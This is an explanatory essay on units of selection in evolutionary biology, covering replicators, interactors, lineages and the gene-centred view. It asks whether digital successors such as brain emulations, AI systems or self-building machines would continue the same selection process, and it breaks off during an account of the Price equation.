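# Which entities are the units of long-run selection, and whether a digital successor would continue the same process

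## What is a unit of selection, and what would it mean for the process to continue?

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity that plays a defined role in natural selection, the process in which some variants in a population leave more descendants than others and so become more common. Darwin mostly had individual organisms in mind. Biologists and philosophers have since proposed genes, cells, groups, species and even ecosystems, and they still disagree, partly over the facts and partly over what "unit of selection" means.

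The disagreement affects how people would judge a digital successor, meaning a non-biological system or population that takes humanity's place in the distant future, after humans decline, merge with it or disappear. The process that produced humans might continue in such a successor, stop, or be replaced by a different process. People who think selection preserves genes over long periods will look for something different in the successor from people who think it preserves lineages or larger systems such as civilisations. "The same process" also has more than one meaning, so two people can agree on every fact about a successor and still disagree about whether the process continues.

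### A herd of deer

*Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005; revised by Elisabeth Lloyd in 2024) opens with a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. The faster deer escape predators more often, so on average they leave more offspring, which tend to be fast as well. After enough generations, the average deer in the herd runs faster than its ancestors did.

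Even this simple story has several characters in it. Predators chase whole deer, so whole deer live or die by their speed. The deer's cells copy genes, including the ones that make for speed, and parents pass those copies on. Meanwhile the herd's line of ancestors and descendants changes. (No individual deer has to get any faster for this to happen.)

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

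- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, or, in Lewontin's shorthand, fitness is heritable.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. If one fails, the deer stop getting faster. For example, if speed depended only on how well a deer ate as a fawn, fast deer would still leave more fawns, but those fawns would be no faster than others.

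Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance. Offspring can inherit traits through genes on chromosomes, through material in the rest of the cell, or through culture. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The individuals need not be organisms, either. If "herd" is substituted for "individual", the conditions describe how one kind of herd could replace another. Lewontin thought the same substitution works at every level from molecules before the origin of life up to ecosystems.

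His best example at the small end was a test-tube experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed a strand of RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, some of which copied faster than the original in particular environments. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Without the chemical, both it and the original doubled every minute, but with the chemical present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. The mixture met all three conditions even though it contained no organisms or cells.

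Selection can also act at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin described gene variants in mice that get into more than half of the successful sperm of males carrying one copy. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, so selection among mice works against these variants. If every mouse in a small population has two copies of a sterility variant, the population dies out, which is selection among populations.

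The conditions *can* hold at a level, but that doesn't show that they do, or that selection there is strong enough to matter. Lewontin complained that in 1970 there was almost no direct evidence for selection on anything except individuals, and he still took the individual to be the primary focus of evolution. Experimenters have since filled part of that gap, especially for groups. Lewontin's wording of the conditions also remains open to revision. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process, then offered two new formulations.

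### Replicators, interactors and lineages

Lewontin's conditions specify when a population will evolve, but not what roles the deer, the genes and the herd play. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the terms "replicators", of which genes are the main example, and "vehicles", the bodies that house replicators and work to preserve and spread them. The philosopher David Hull thought Dawkins's replicators had two roles, copying themselves and affecting their own survival by interacting with the environment. He gave the second role its own name and added a term for what results. The definitions below follow Hull's *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988).

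A replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". Because the replications must be successive, a template that produces many copies of itself doesn't qualify unless those copies also produce copies. Dawkins had drawn a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* illustrates it with a chicken, in which DNA in the egg, but not in the wing, may become the ancestor of an endless line of copies. Only replicators that can have such a line of descendants matter much for long-run questions.

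An interactor is something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and thereby causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A deer is an obvious example. Hull allowed for interactors at every level from genes up, possibly as far as species. His term implies less than "vehicle" does, because an interactor doesn't have to be a machine that genes build and ride in.

Hull defines selection as a process in which interactors die out or multiply at different rates, which causes their replicators to last at different rates. The causal link is essential. If lightning happens to kill the fast deer, the genes for speed become rarer, but biologists call this drift rather than selection because it happened by chance.

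A lineage is an entity that persists through time, changed or unchanged, because of replication. Hull contrasts lineages with the solar system, which has lasted a very long time and changed a good deal but isn't a lineage, because no copying connects its earlier and later states. A lineage can exist without selection. For example, a line of deer would still be a lineage if every animal left the same number of fawns.

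Hull also argued that a gene can change only slightly before it stops being that gene, while a deer can change considerably, though not without limit. A lineage can change indefinitely because its organisation is loose. Hull therefore held that nothing that functions as a replicator, such as a gene, or as an interactor, such as a deer, can also function as a lineage. If he was right, only a lineage could survive a large transformation.

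He wanted such general terms so that he could apply them to science. Scientific ideas change far too quickly for changes in human genes to explain it, so if their history is a selection process, what scientists pass on must travel through language. Critics reply that ideas make poor replicators because people garble them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication* answers that antibody-producing cells in the immune system mutate at much higher rates than ideas do, and selection still works on them. That seems a good answer to the objection about accuracy, but it doesn't show that anything in culture is a replicator.

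### Four questions about the same animals

Lloyd argued that Hull's two roles, replicator and interactor, didn't cover everything people disagreed about. She separated four questions, each of which someone has treated as *the* question about units of selection. Hull accepted her additions.

| Question | Name of the role | Answer for the deer |
|---|---|---|
| What does selection act on? | Interactor | The individual deer |
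| What passes on its structure? | Replicator | The genes that make for speed |
| What benefits in the long run? | Beneficiary | The surviving gene variants, for Dawkins; the herd's lineage is another candidate |
| What acquires adaptations? | Manifestor of adaptation | The deer, if selection has built better runners; perhaps nothing, if fast deer have only become more common |

The last row needs explaining because biologists use "adaptation" in two senses. In the weaker sense, an adaptation is any trait that results from selection. The usual example is the peppered moth. Dark moths became more common when industrial pollution changed their surroundings, but they had existed before then. In the stronger sense, which Lloyd calls the engineering sense, selection has to accumulate changes until the population contains something new. The beaks of Darwin's finches qualify because their shapes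 go beyond anything in the ancestral population. A herd of deer would show adaptation only in the weaker sense if its fast members had become the majority, but in the stronger sense if selection had reshaped its legs over ten thousand generations.

The bearer of an adaptation can also be larger than the animal that carries the trait. Suárez and Lloyd, in *Units of Selection*, give the example of the honeybee's barbed sting, which kills the bee that uses it but protects the colony. They assign that adaptation to the colony. In principle, a herd of deer could also bear an adaptation. Some deer might act as lookouts, and predators might catch them more often than other deer. If herds with lookouts still outlasted herds without them for long enough for selection to refine the behaviour, the herd would be the candidate bearer of lookout behaviour. The individual deer would remain the candidate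 for speed, and genes might do the copying in both cases.

Lloyd writes surprisingly little about the long-run beneficiary in her entry. She gives two obvious answers, the species or lineage and the surviving genes. She found no author who defends the species or lineage. Dawkins defends the genes, but partly by definition, since he requires a beneficiary to start the causal chain and not merely to be present at its end. Suárez and Lloyd leave the beneficiary out of their own list of three roles. This is awkward for anyone who asks what selection preserves over long periods, because the beneficiary question is the closest to that one and has received the least attention.

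Separating these questions makes some famous disputes look less like disputes. A biologist who calls the gene the unit of selection, meaning that genes pass on their structure, isn't contradicting one who calls the organism the unit, meaning that predators eat organisms. The biologist John Maynard Smith thought Lloyd was right about the source of the confusion, but feared that it would not easily end. Other disputes remain. For example, definitions can't settle whether herds ever act as interactors, because that depends on facts about herds.

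Godfrey-Smith denies that questions about the unit of selection are ambiguous, in a 2009 passage that Suárez and Lloyd quote. He says the units are just the members of a Darwinian population, a collection of things that vary, reproduce at different rates and pass their differences on. Depending on the level, the units could be the deer, their cells or their genes. His proposal applies a single test at every level, and it suits the question of whether a successor would evolve. It helps less with the question of what lasts, since a Darwinian population can replace all its members and most of their traits and still be one. Whichever side has the better account of the phrase, the four questions can have different answers, as they do for the deer, so we learn little from a claim that something "is the unit" until we know which role the speaker means.

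### Three meanings of "the same process"

Suppose someone asks whether the process that made deer run fast is still going on a million years later. "The process" could mean one particular chain of events, a type of event, or something that the events have preserved.

Continuation by descent means that the later population belongs to the same line of ancestors and descendants as the earlier one. This is Hull's notion of a lineage, and it allows for enormous change. Humans descend from fish in an unbroken line, although we look very little like them. Each generation must be linked to the next in the right way, but philosophers disagree about what that link requires. James Griesemer holds that a parent must pass on some of its own material, as a dividing cell does. Godfrey-Smith requires only that we can tell who came from whom. They disagree about retroviruses, where Griesemer sees material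 passing from one generation to the next and Godfrey-Smith does not. The choice between their views will matter much more for things made in factories.

A lineage also may not always form a single thing that could continue. In *The metaphysics of evolution*, Dupré (2017) treats organisms and species as processes rather than objects, and argues that only sexual species meet the conditions for being one individual process. On that view, a clonal line of bacteria has ancestors and descendants but is not a single process.

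Continuation in kind means that Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and selection still hold, whether or not the line of descent is the same. If life arose independently on another planet, natural selection would be going on there just as it does here, whether or not any deer survived. The conditions can also hold briefly. In a deer's immune system, cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply, and their descendants improve at binding to it. This is a selection process within the animal, but its results are lost when the deer dies. Some biologists would extend the notion to systems that do not reproduce at all, which selection sorts by how long they last.

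Continuation of pattern means that the same organisation or information lasts, whatever it is made of. Genes give this idea some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on replication, a gene loses half of its material each time a cell copies it, so no gene lasts long as a physical object, but the information in its structure endures. A deer genome on a hard disk would preserve that information even if there were no deer and no selection. However, according to the same entry, there is no agreed account of what "information" means in biology. Anyone who claims that a pattern has survived therefore needs to specify which pattern they mean and how much of it must remain.

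The three meanings do not always apply together. The descendants of fish have continuity of descent but very little of the old pattern, life on the other planet has only continuity in kind, and the hard disk has only the pattern.

None of the three senses of continuing settles whether the outcome is good. Lewontin counted tumours as natural selection among cells, in which fast-dividing cells crowd out normal ones. A tumour's cells descend from the patient's own cells, they vary, compete and pass on their differences, and they carry most of the patient's genome. The process therefore continues in all three senses even when the tumour is killing the patient. Doctors ended a long lineage when they eradicated smallpox, and hardly anybody thinks this counts against what they did. "Benefit" in Lloyd's third question doesn't imply a good outcome either. A gene variant that spreads through a population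 of mice and sterilises them has benefited for a while in the only sense the term covers.

### Four imagined successors

People arguing about digital successors tend to switch between quite different scenarios, so it helps to define a few and ask the same questions about each.

1. Software emulations of particular human brains. Someone scans a person's brain in such detail that a computer can run a working model of it, with that person's memories and habits. Nobody has done this for a human being, and the case simply assumes that it works.
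2. AI systems trained on human writing that outlast humans. These systems have learned from what a great many people wrote, but none of them is a model of any one person. They keep running, and keep producing later systems, after the last human has died.
3. Human and AI pairs inherited together. Children receive genes from their parents and, along with them, a copy of the family's AI system, and over time neither partner can manage without the other. Biology has rough precedents. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, describes major transitions in which free-living units that once survived and reproduced alone became parts of a larger whole.
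4. Machines that humans built but that carry no human data. The machines gather materials, build more machines and learn from their own contact with the world. They contain no brain scans, no human writing and no human genomes. Humans did design the first of them, and whether that is a connection of the right sort is part of what the case is for.

These descriptions are deliberately incomplete. The first case covers both a single emulation running undisturbed in a vault and a population of millions that make altered copies of themselves and compete for hardware. Lewontin's three conditions apply only to populations, so they don't apply to the single emulation, but the millions could meet all three. The other cases also don't specify whether there is a population that meets the conditions. Before asking whether one of these successors continues the process, we need to know whether its members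 vary, whether they pass on their differences, and who or what determines which of them get copied.

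## If genes are the units, does a successor without DNA break the chain?

On the gene-centred view, what selection preserves over long periods is genes. They last as copies, while everything that carries them is temporary. The American biologist George Williams set out this view in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Dawkins extended it ten years later in *The Selfish Gene*. Of the four imagined successors, only the human-AI pairs contain DNA. If genes must consist of DNA, the other three seem to end the process, or at least humanity's part in it. But Williams defined a gene differently from Dawkins, and his definition doesn't require DNA.

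### Why a gene can outlast a body

Williams argued that selection among bodies can't produce cumulative change by itself, because no body lasts long enough. A deer results from one genome developing in one set of surroundings, and even the fastest deer dies without being duplicated. Its genome lasts no longer, because "meiosis and recombination destroy genotypes as surely as death", as Williams wrote. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that makes eggs and sperm. During meiosis, paired chromosomes swap stretches of DNA, which is called recombination, and each egg or sperm receives only one chromosome from each pair.

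A doe passes half of her genome to each fawn and, on average, a quarter to each of that fawn's offspring. After *n* generations the expected share is (1/2)^*n*, or about 3% after five generations and about 0.1% after ten. The actual share varies because DNA is passed on in long stretches, and many tenth-generation descendants inherit none of hers.

Suppose the doe has one copy of a gene variant. Each fawn has a one-half chance of inheriting it, and inherits either all of it or none. Along any one line of descent, the chance that the variant survives ten generations is also 1 in 1,024, so its odds are no better than those of the rest of her genome. But a descendant that inherits the variant has all of it, whereas no descendant has anything like the doe's whole genome.

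The variant can also keep its expected number of copies constant. If every deer leaves two offspring and the doe's descendants don't interbreed, she has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, and the expected number of copies among them is exactly one. By chance, the variant has disappeared by then about 74% of the time, and in the other cases there are about four copies on average. If the variant causes its carriers to leave 1% more offspring than other deer, the expected number of copies grows by 1% per generation as long as the variant stays rare. That multiplies it by 2.7 in a hundred generations and by about 21,000 in a thousand. The doe's genome can't multiply this way, however many offspring she leaves, because meiosis breaks it up.

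Dawkins listed three properties of a successful replicator: longevity, fecundity (how many copies it produces) and copying fidelity (how accurate the copies are). He came to use "longevity" to mean how long a gene lasts in the form of copies. High fecundity and fidelity both contribute to it.

Williams counted something as a gene, in his evolutionary sense, only if selection for or against it was several or many times stronger than its rate of change. DNA meets this condition easily. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) gives its error rate as between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 billion per letter copied. Even at the higher rate, a gene of 1,000 letters changes only about once in 100,000 copies, so a 1% advantage is a thousand times larger than the rate of change. For RNA, the related molecule that may have carried heredity before DNA, the paper gives a rate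 as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the same gene would change about once in every ten copies, which is too often for a 1% advantage to meet Williams's condition.

For Dawkins, the length of DNA that counts as one gene depends on how often recombination breaks it up. In a species without sex, nothing breaks up the genome, so he was willing to treat all of it as one replicator. He still denied that the organism was a replicator, because organisms don't pass on changes to their bodies. A deer with a torn ear, for example, has fawns with whole ears. Both points matter for software, because copying usually reproduces the whole program, including any changes made to it.

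The gene-centred view became popular largely because it explains behaviour that doesn't benefit the animal itself. Suppose a gene makes deer give alarm calls. The biologist William Hamilton showed that such a gene can spread, even if calling leaves the caller worse off, when *pB* > *C*. Here *C* is the number of offspring the caller loses, *B* is the number a relative gains, and *p* is the probability that the relative carries a copy of the same gene. For a full sibling *p* is 1/2, and for a first cousin it is 1/8. If a call loses the caller 0.1 offspring and gains the relative 0.3, selection favours the call when the relative is a full sibling (*pB* is 0.15, more than 0.1) but not when it is a first cousin (*pB* is about 0.04, less than 0.1).

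Williams and Dawkins concluded that genes are the long-run beneficiaries of selection, because nothing else in a sexual species lasts long enough to benefit. "Benefit" here doesn't imply purpose. In *Replicators and Vehicles*, Dawkins wrote that wings are for flying and spiders' webs are for catching insects, but that DNA isn't for anything.

### Active copies and dead ends

Dawkins defined a replicator broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", so a photocopied shopping list counts as one. He then drew two distinctions, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of devices that copy themselves, adopts as design categories for machines.

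An active replicator influences its own chance of replication. Most familiar genes are active because they affect the body's survival and reproduction, and so how many copies they leave. A passive replicator has no such influence. The standard example is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies but never transcribes.

Dawkins also separated germ-line replicators, like the DNA in a chicken's egg, from dead-end replicators, like the DNA in a chicken's wing, whose line of copies has to stop. Combining this distinction with the previous one gives four kinds of copy inside one deer.

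| | Germ-line | Dead-end |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A gene for speed in an egg cell | An antibody gene in an immune cell |
| Passive | DNA in an egg cell that no cell reads | The same DNA in a skin cell |

The antibody gene is highly active and effective, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) classes it with the body rather than the germ line, so it does not persist in the long run. Lasting adaptations need copies that are both active and in the germ line.

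### Do genes cause selection or only record it?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the gene-centred view confuses bookkeeping with causation. When wolves kill the slower deer, the gene for speed becomes more common, and a biologist can record this as a change in gene frequencies. Gould thought such changes record selection without causing it, as a shop's accounts record its sales.

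The objection is strongest against Dawkins's later position. He at first gave replicators and vehicles, such as organisms, equally important roles. He later wrote that he had "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it", and claimed that biologists should leave organisms out of the basic description of selection.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny, Philip Kitcher and Ken Waters replied that one can always describe selection as acting on genes, provided that one counts everything around a gene, including other genes, as its environment. They thought this description was as good as one in terms of organisms or groups, so there was no point in arguing over which unit is the "real" one.

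Their best-known example is sickle-cell anaemia. Call the normal version of a haemoglobin gene A and the sickle version S. People with two copies of S have the disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of each do best, because a single S protects them. It looks as though selection acts on the pair, since S is good in one combination and terrible in another. Sterelny and Kitcher instead sort the copies of A by their neighbour. Some copies sit next to an A and others next to an S, and these are two environments for the same gene. The average fitness of A is then

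*W*(A) = *p* × *w*(AA) + *q* × *w*(AS),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of A and S in the population, and each *w* is the fitness of people with that pair. The formula for S is the same with *w*(AS) and *w*(SS).

In an invented example, *w*(AS) is 1, *w*(AA) is 0.9 and *w*(SS) is 0.2. When S makes up 5% of the copies of the gene, its average fitness is 0.96 against 0.905 for A, so it spreads. At 20%, its average fitness is 0.84 against 0.92, so it declines. The population settles at about 11% S. The gene-level description correctly accounts for all of these results.

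Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, replied that the formula works only because someone has already measured the fitness of whole people. Each *w* describes a pair of genes in a body. In her view, the causes in the gene-level model come from the organism-level model, renamed as parts of the gene's environment.

She made the same point with the house mice whose sterility variant sometimes wipes out small populations. In males with one copy, more than 80% of sperm carry the variant, rather than the expected 50%. Lewontin and Leslie Dunn allowed for this and for the sterility of males with two copies, and still found the variant less common than predicted. Their predictions came closer to the real numbers when they added the extinction of whole groups. Waters can redescribe a doomed group as one more environment for the gene, but Lloyd asks how he would have known to include that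 environment.

A defender of genes might answthat borrowing those measurements doesn't mean the gene has no causal role. The mouse variant does increase its own share of the sperm, and no benefit to the mouse explains that. Lloyd can accept this, because a gene that acts directly is itself an interactor. She argues that the gene-level description depends on the others, and she seems to be right about that.

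Gould's objection does less damage to the claim about long-run benefit. By 1992 Williams agreed that selection acts on interactors at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, but he still called replicators the units because they are what benefits in the long term. Lloyd rightly calls the beneficiary question a sideshow in the debate about interactors, but it is central to the question of what lasts, which an accurate record of gene frequencies can answer. Gould's objection does rule out inferring from "genes are what lasts" that "the process consists of genes lasting". If gene frequencies are only a record of selection, selection could continue in a successor that has no genes, much as a shop can keep trading after it changes its accounting system.

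### A molecule or its information?

Williams called genes "cybernetic abstractions", and his definition covers hereditary information in any medium, provided it meets his condition on selection. Dawkins took most of his argument from Williams but defined a gene as a portion of chromosomal material. A gene can therefore mean a piece of DNA and its line of DNA copies (the molecular reading) or the sequence, in whatever material carries it (the informational reading).

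Dawkins also described genes as information. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he described willow seeds drifting past his window and insisted that it was literally raining instructions, as plainly as if it were raining floppy disks. But he defined the selfish gene as all the *replicas* of a particular bit of DNA, which matters for successors because it requires the members to be related by copying. An identical sequence that arose by chance on another planet would not be a surviving copy.

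Griesemer thinks the informational reading gives up too much. If the theory leaves out all reference to matter so that it can also cover culture, it no longer implies that genes are inside organisms, or even parts of them. It can describe replicators and vehicles as going together, but it can't explain how one produces the other. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* quotes a related point from the physicist Rolf Landauer, that information "is always tied to a physical representation". So even on the informational reading, a gene survives only through an unbroken series of physical copies, although the material can change from one copy to the next.

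On the molecular reading, a human genome on a hard disk is a description of genes that have not survived, while on the informational reading it is an unusually good copy of them. Gillings and colleagues note that digital copying is essentially free of errors, and that researchers have already rebuilt a bacterial genome from a stored sequence. They think the same should be possible in principle for animals and plants, but it would require a much better understanding of how organisms develop. A sequence alone isn't enough, because genes need a great deal of molecular machinery to replicate.

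Even so, the copy on the disk seems to be passive, because backup software duplicates the file whatever sequence it contains. This could change if people copied some sequences more than others because of their content, as they might with a gene that causes a disease. The sequence would then influence its own replication through people's interest in it rather than through a body. The copy is also a dead end unless somebody has the means and the wish to build an organism from it, in which case it resembles a seed in a freezer.

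Williams's own definition of a gene raises another problem for the stored genome, because it requires selection for or against the information. A file that sits in a vault for a million years is under no selection, so it isn't a gene in his evolutionary sense, even though every letter is intact.

### Genetic takeover

Heredity can change its material without stopping. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith called this genetic takeover and proposed it as part of a theory of the origin of life. He doubted that molecules as complicated as RNA and other nucleic acids could have formed and started copying themselves unaided. He suggested that the first genes were patterns of irregularities in clay crystals, which could be copied as the crystals grew layer by layer and broke apart.

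The takeover then goes roughly as follows:

1. Clay crystals vary and copy their patterns, and selection favours the patterns that help the crystals grow and spread.
2. Some of these clay systems start to produce organic molecules, which are useful for some reason that has nothing to do with heredity.
3. One kind of organic molecule happens to be able to copy itself inside the clay system. For a while both materials carry heredity.
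4. The organic molecules copy more accurately and do more, so systems come to depend on them, and selection eventually dispenses with the clay.

Nobody has confirmed that this happened, and it is one of several speculative accounts. But the mechanism is coherent, and it doesn't require the new genes to contain any translation of the old ones. If Cairns-Smith was right, bacteria descend from clay systems in an unbroken line but carry none of the clay's hereditary information.

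Many biologists think that RNA carried heredity before DNA did. Gillings and colleagues date the change to about 3.8 billion years ago and count it among the major transitions in how life stores information. DNA's lower error rate allowed much longer genomes. The RNA viruses in their comparison have genomes of at most about 30,000 letters, while cells have between a million and 100 billion. RNA and DNA also use nearly the same alphabet, so a sequence could survive the change of material. If a gene has to be DNA, this transition would have broken the chain. Hardly anyone would describe it that way, which is a reason to doubt that this strict molecular definition captures what biologists care about.

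So a takeover can keep the information, as in the RNA case, or lose it, as in the clay case. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988) without settling on one of these. Humans pass on a great deal outside their genes, through speech, writing and technology, and this cultural inheritance has grown much faster than genes can change. Genes still matter to it because culture depends on human bodies, which depend on genes. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. Culture could then continue without human bodies, and genes would no longer be needed. He regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, hence the title. He also thought that a person is a pattern and not the body that runs it, so human minds could move into machines as well.

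The comparison with clay works better for the earlier steps than for the last. Dawkins counts a spider's web as part of the spider's phenotype, the observable effects of its genes, because genes influence how spiders build. Computers could likewise count as a very indirect effect of human genes. Like the organic molecules in the second step, they are useful to people for reasons that have nothing to do with heredity. But in the last step of Cairns-Smith's account, systems that use the new material out-reproduce those that don't. People who use computers don't obviously have more children than people who don't, so if machines displace genes, it will have to be for some other reason.

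The amount of digital data also doesn't show that a takeover has begun. Gillings and colleagues estimated that the world stored about 500 times as much digital information in 2014 as the genomes of everyone alive contained. At the growth rates of the time, they expected it to match the information in all the DNA in all the cells on Earth in about 110 years. But most of that data is material such as videos, which nothing uses to build another storage system, whereas a gene's information helps produce the body that copies it.

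### Machine-copied information and the leash

Dawkins's own theory led him to expect that once a new kind of replicator can copy itself, "the new replicators will tend to take over" and begin an evolution of their own. His candidate was the meme, a unit of culture, such as a tune or a fashion, that spreads when people imitate each other.

Memes haven't fared well as a scientific idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers had largely abandoned them by 2022, although other theories of cultural evolution have absorbed some of the insights. Besides the complaint that people garble ideas, critics doubted that culture comes in separate units at all. (Some philosophers think selection doesn't need replicators anyway.)

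The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who had defended memes in *The Meme Machine* (1999), later argued that machines were producing a third replicator, after genes and memes. She meant digital information that machines copy, vary and select without involving a human brain. The complaint about accuracy hardly applies to digital copying. Gillings and colleagues give error rates from about 1 in a million down to 1 in 10^17, and engineers can adjust the rate to suit the purpose. Files also have clear boundaries. It is much less clear whether machines do the selecting. When a video spreads because millions of people choose to watch it, people are still selecting what the machines copy.

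The main objection to this is that genes keep culture "on a leash", as the biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson put it in 1981. El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle (2014) gave the argument a mathematical form. If a cultural practice spreads even though it reduces the number of children people have, people whose genes make them less inclined to adopt such practices will leave more descendants, and over time humans will evolve to be choosier about what they learn. Culture can diverge from what favours genetic fitness for a while, but selection on genes will keep bringing it back, so it can never become fully independent.

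The blog page *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015) collects several replies, the best of which is that selection against an outcome doesn't prevent it. Selection presumably favoured dodos that avoided being killed, but dodos still went extinct. Parasites sometimes exterminate their hosts even though selection favours resistant hosts, and the page cites evidence that avian malaria and birdpox wiped out a large part of Hawaii's native birds in the late nineteenth century. A parasite is especially dangerous when it has other hosts. Culture would be in that position if it could reproduce through networked machines and no longer needed people.

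This reply seems right about what is possible, but the blog is too harsh when it calls the original argument a joke. El Mouden and colleagues were describing culture that passes through human learners, where the leash is plausible. The leash works by changing how people learn, which takes many generations. But Gillings and colleagues estimate that the share of the world's stored information in digital form rose from under 1% to over 99% in less than thirty years, about one human generation. And a gene that makes people choosier learners has no direct effect on what one machine copies from another. Peter Richerson, who helped found the modern theory of cultural evolution, has also questioned whether genes hold the leash, since culture has driven some of the changes in human genes.

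Machines still depend on people. An article on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, lists what AI would need to exist without them. Robots would have to repair the hardware, recycle its materials and mine new ones, and the whole system would have to adapt as its surroundings changed. Living things already do all of this, with molecular machinery so compact that DNA stores a bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms. Gillings and colleagues play down the difference by comparing a computer without power to a plant deprived of energy. But plants get their own energy, whereas computers rely on people to supply it. Until machines can look after themselves, anything that ends humanity will also end them, so they can't take over from people.

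### The four successors under each reading

In all four cases, we assume that this problem has been solved. The table shows what happens to human genes in each case and what might replicate in their place.

| Successor | Genes as molecules | Genes as information | Other possible replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations | End | End, unless someone also keeps the genomes | Whole emulations |
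| AI systems trained on human writing | End | Survive only as stored sequences, probably passive | Human ideas and texts; parts of the AI systems |
| Human and AI pairs | Continue | Continue | The family's AI system |
| Machines with no human data | End | End | Machine designs |

Brain emulations may be the most surprising entry because they seem to preserve more of a person than any of the others, but none of the person's genes. A brain scan records what genes and experience together produced, but it doesn't record the DNA sequence, and nobody could work the sequence out from the scan. In Williams's terms, emulation preserves what the temporary body achieved without the genes that were supposed to outlast it.

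On the other hand, Dawkins's two reasons for not counting organisms as replicators don't apply to an emulation. Nothing like meiosis breaks it up, and a copy includes everything it has learned. So the whole emulation could be a replicator, even though the person it came from never was. If there were millions of emulations and their traits affected how many copies each left, they would be active, germ-line replicators of a new kind. A single emulation stored in a vault would be passive, like the genome on the disk.

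If the successors were AI systems trained on human writing, a gene-centred theorist would have to consider genes and culture separately. The systems might keep databases of human genomes, and on the informational reading those sequences would survive. They would be passive copies unless the systems used them to make people again. Human ideas could do better if each generation of systems learned from text that the last one kept or produced. Some of what humans wrote could then go on being copied for a very long time, and its content would affect whether it was copied. Whether that would make ideas replicators is as disputed as it is for human culture.

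The human-AI pairs are the only case in which the molecular chain clearly continues, because each child still receives half of each parent's genome. The description doesn't specify how the AI is inherited when two people from different families have children. If they keep only one family's system, the AI passes down like a very large gene, whole or not at all. The pairs are at the third step in Cairns-Smith's sequence, where one system has two hereditary materials, but nothing guarantees that they stay there. If selection came to depend only on differences between the AI partners, human genes could still be copied but no longer affect which pairs succeed.

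Machines with no human data resemble the end of Cairns-Smith's clay story. They carry no information from human genes or text, just as a bacterium would carry none from clay. If their designs vary and the better ones leave more copies, the same kind of selection continues, but with replicators that began when humans built the first machine. However, Cairns-Smith's new genes evolved inside the old organisms, while people would have assembled these machines from parts. We can't determine whether that difference matters from a theory that only counts copies.

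None of the verdicts implies that DNA itself comes to an end. Humans share many of their genes with other animals by common descent, and some with yeast. If humans disappeared but deer, yeast and bacteria survived, most of the long-lasting genes in the human genome would carry on in other organisms, whatever machines were doing. On the gene-centred view, the loss of humanity would remove one kind of vehicle and the variants found only in it. According to the OUPblog article, the expanding Sun will make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, so any genes that survive beyond then will have to be somewhere else.

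## How can we tell whether selection acts on organisms, groups or species?

Gene frequencies can change because wolves kill slow deer, because herds with good lookouts outlast other herds, or because whole species die out. Gould and Lloyd (1999) explain in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* why gene counts alone can't tell us which of these happened. When a species goes extinct, its animals and their genes disappear too, so selection at a high level changes the counts at every level below. Selection at a low level need not affect the levels above. For example, a gene can multiply within a genome without affecting how the deer, the herd or the species fares. Gene counts are therefore the best record of change, but to find out what caused a change, we have to look at interactors, the things that interact with their environment as wholes.

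Gould and Lloyd argue that genes, cell lineages, organisms, local populations and species can all be interactors, often at the same time. They ask three things of a candidate:

- It has a distinct beginning, a distinct end and enough stability in between.
- It has offspring, which resemble it more than they resemble other members of its generation.
- It has a trait that affects, through its dealings with the environment, how much hereditary material it leaves.

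A deer easily qualifies as an individual that selection can act on, and Gould and Lloyd think a species does too. A species begins when it splits off from another species and ends when it dies out. Its members breed with each other and not with outsiders, which keeps the species distinct much as skin and an immune system keep a deer distinct.

But a species is less integrated than an organism. A deer's body suppresses competition among its cells, and when it fails to, the result is cancer. A deer species doesn't suppress competition among its members, and may even gain from it. Gould and Lloyd think biologists have underrated species by expecting them to have the coordinated parts of an animal.

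### Splitting a change between two levels

If selection can act at several levels at once, we need some way to work out how much of a change comes from each. The usual tool is an equation that the population geneticist George Price devised in the early 1970s. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, give a version for groups of equal size, which in slightly simplified notation is

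Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*)/*w̄* + E[Cov(*w*, *z*)]/*w̄*

The symbols mean the following:

- *z* is an individual's trait value. In the example below, it is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else.
- *w* is the individual's fitness, here its number of offspring.
- *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* in one group.
- *z̄* and *w̄* are the averages in the whole population, and Δ*z̄* is the change in *z̄* from parents to offspring.
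- Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The first covariance compares groups with each other, and the second compares individuals within one group.
- E is the average over all the groups.

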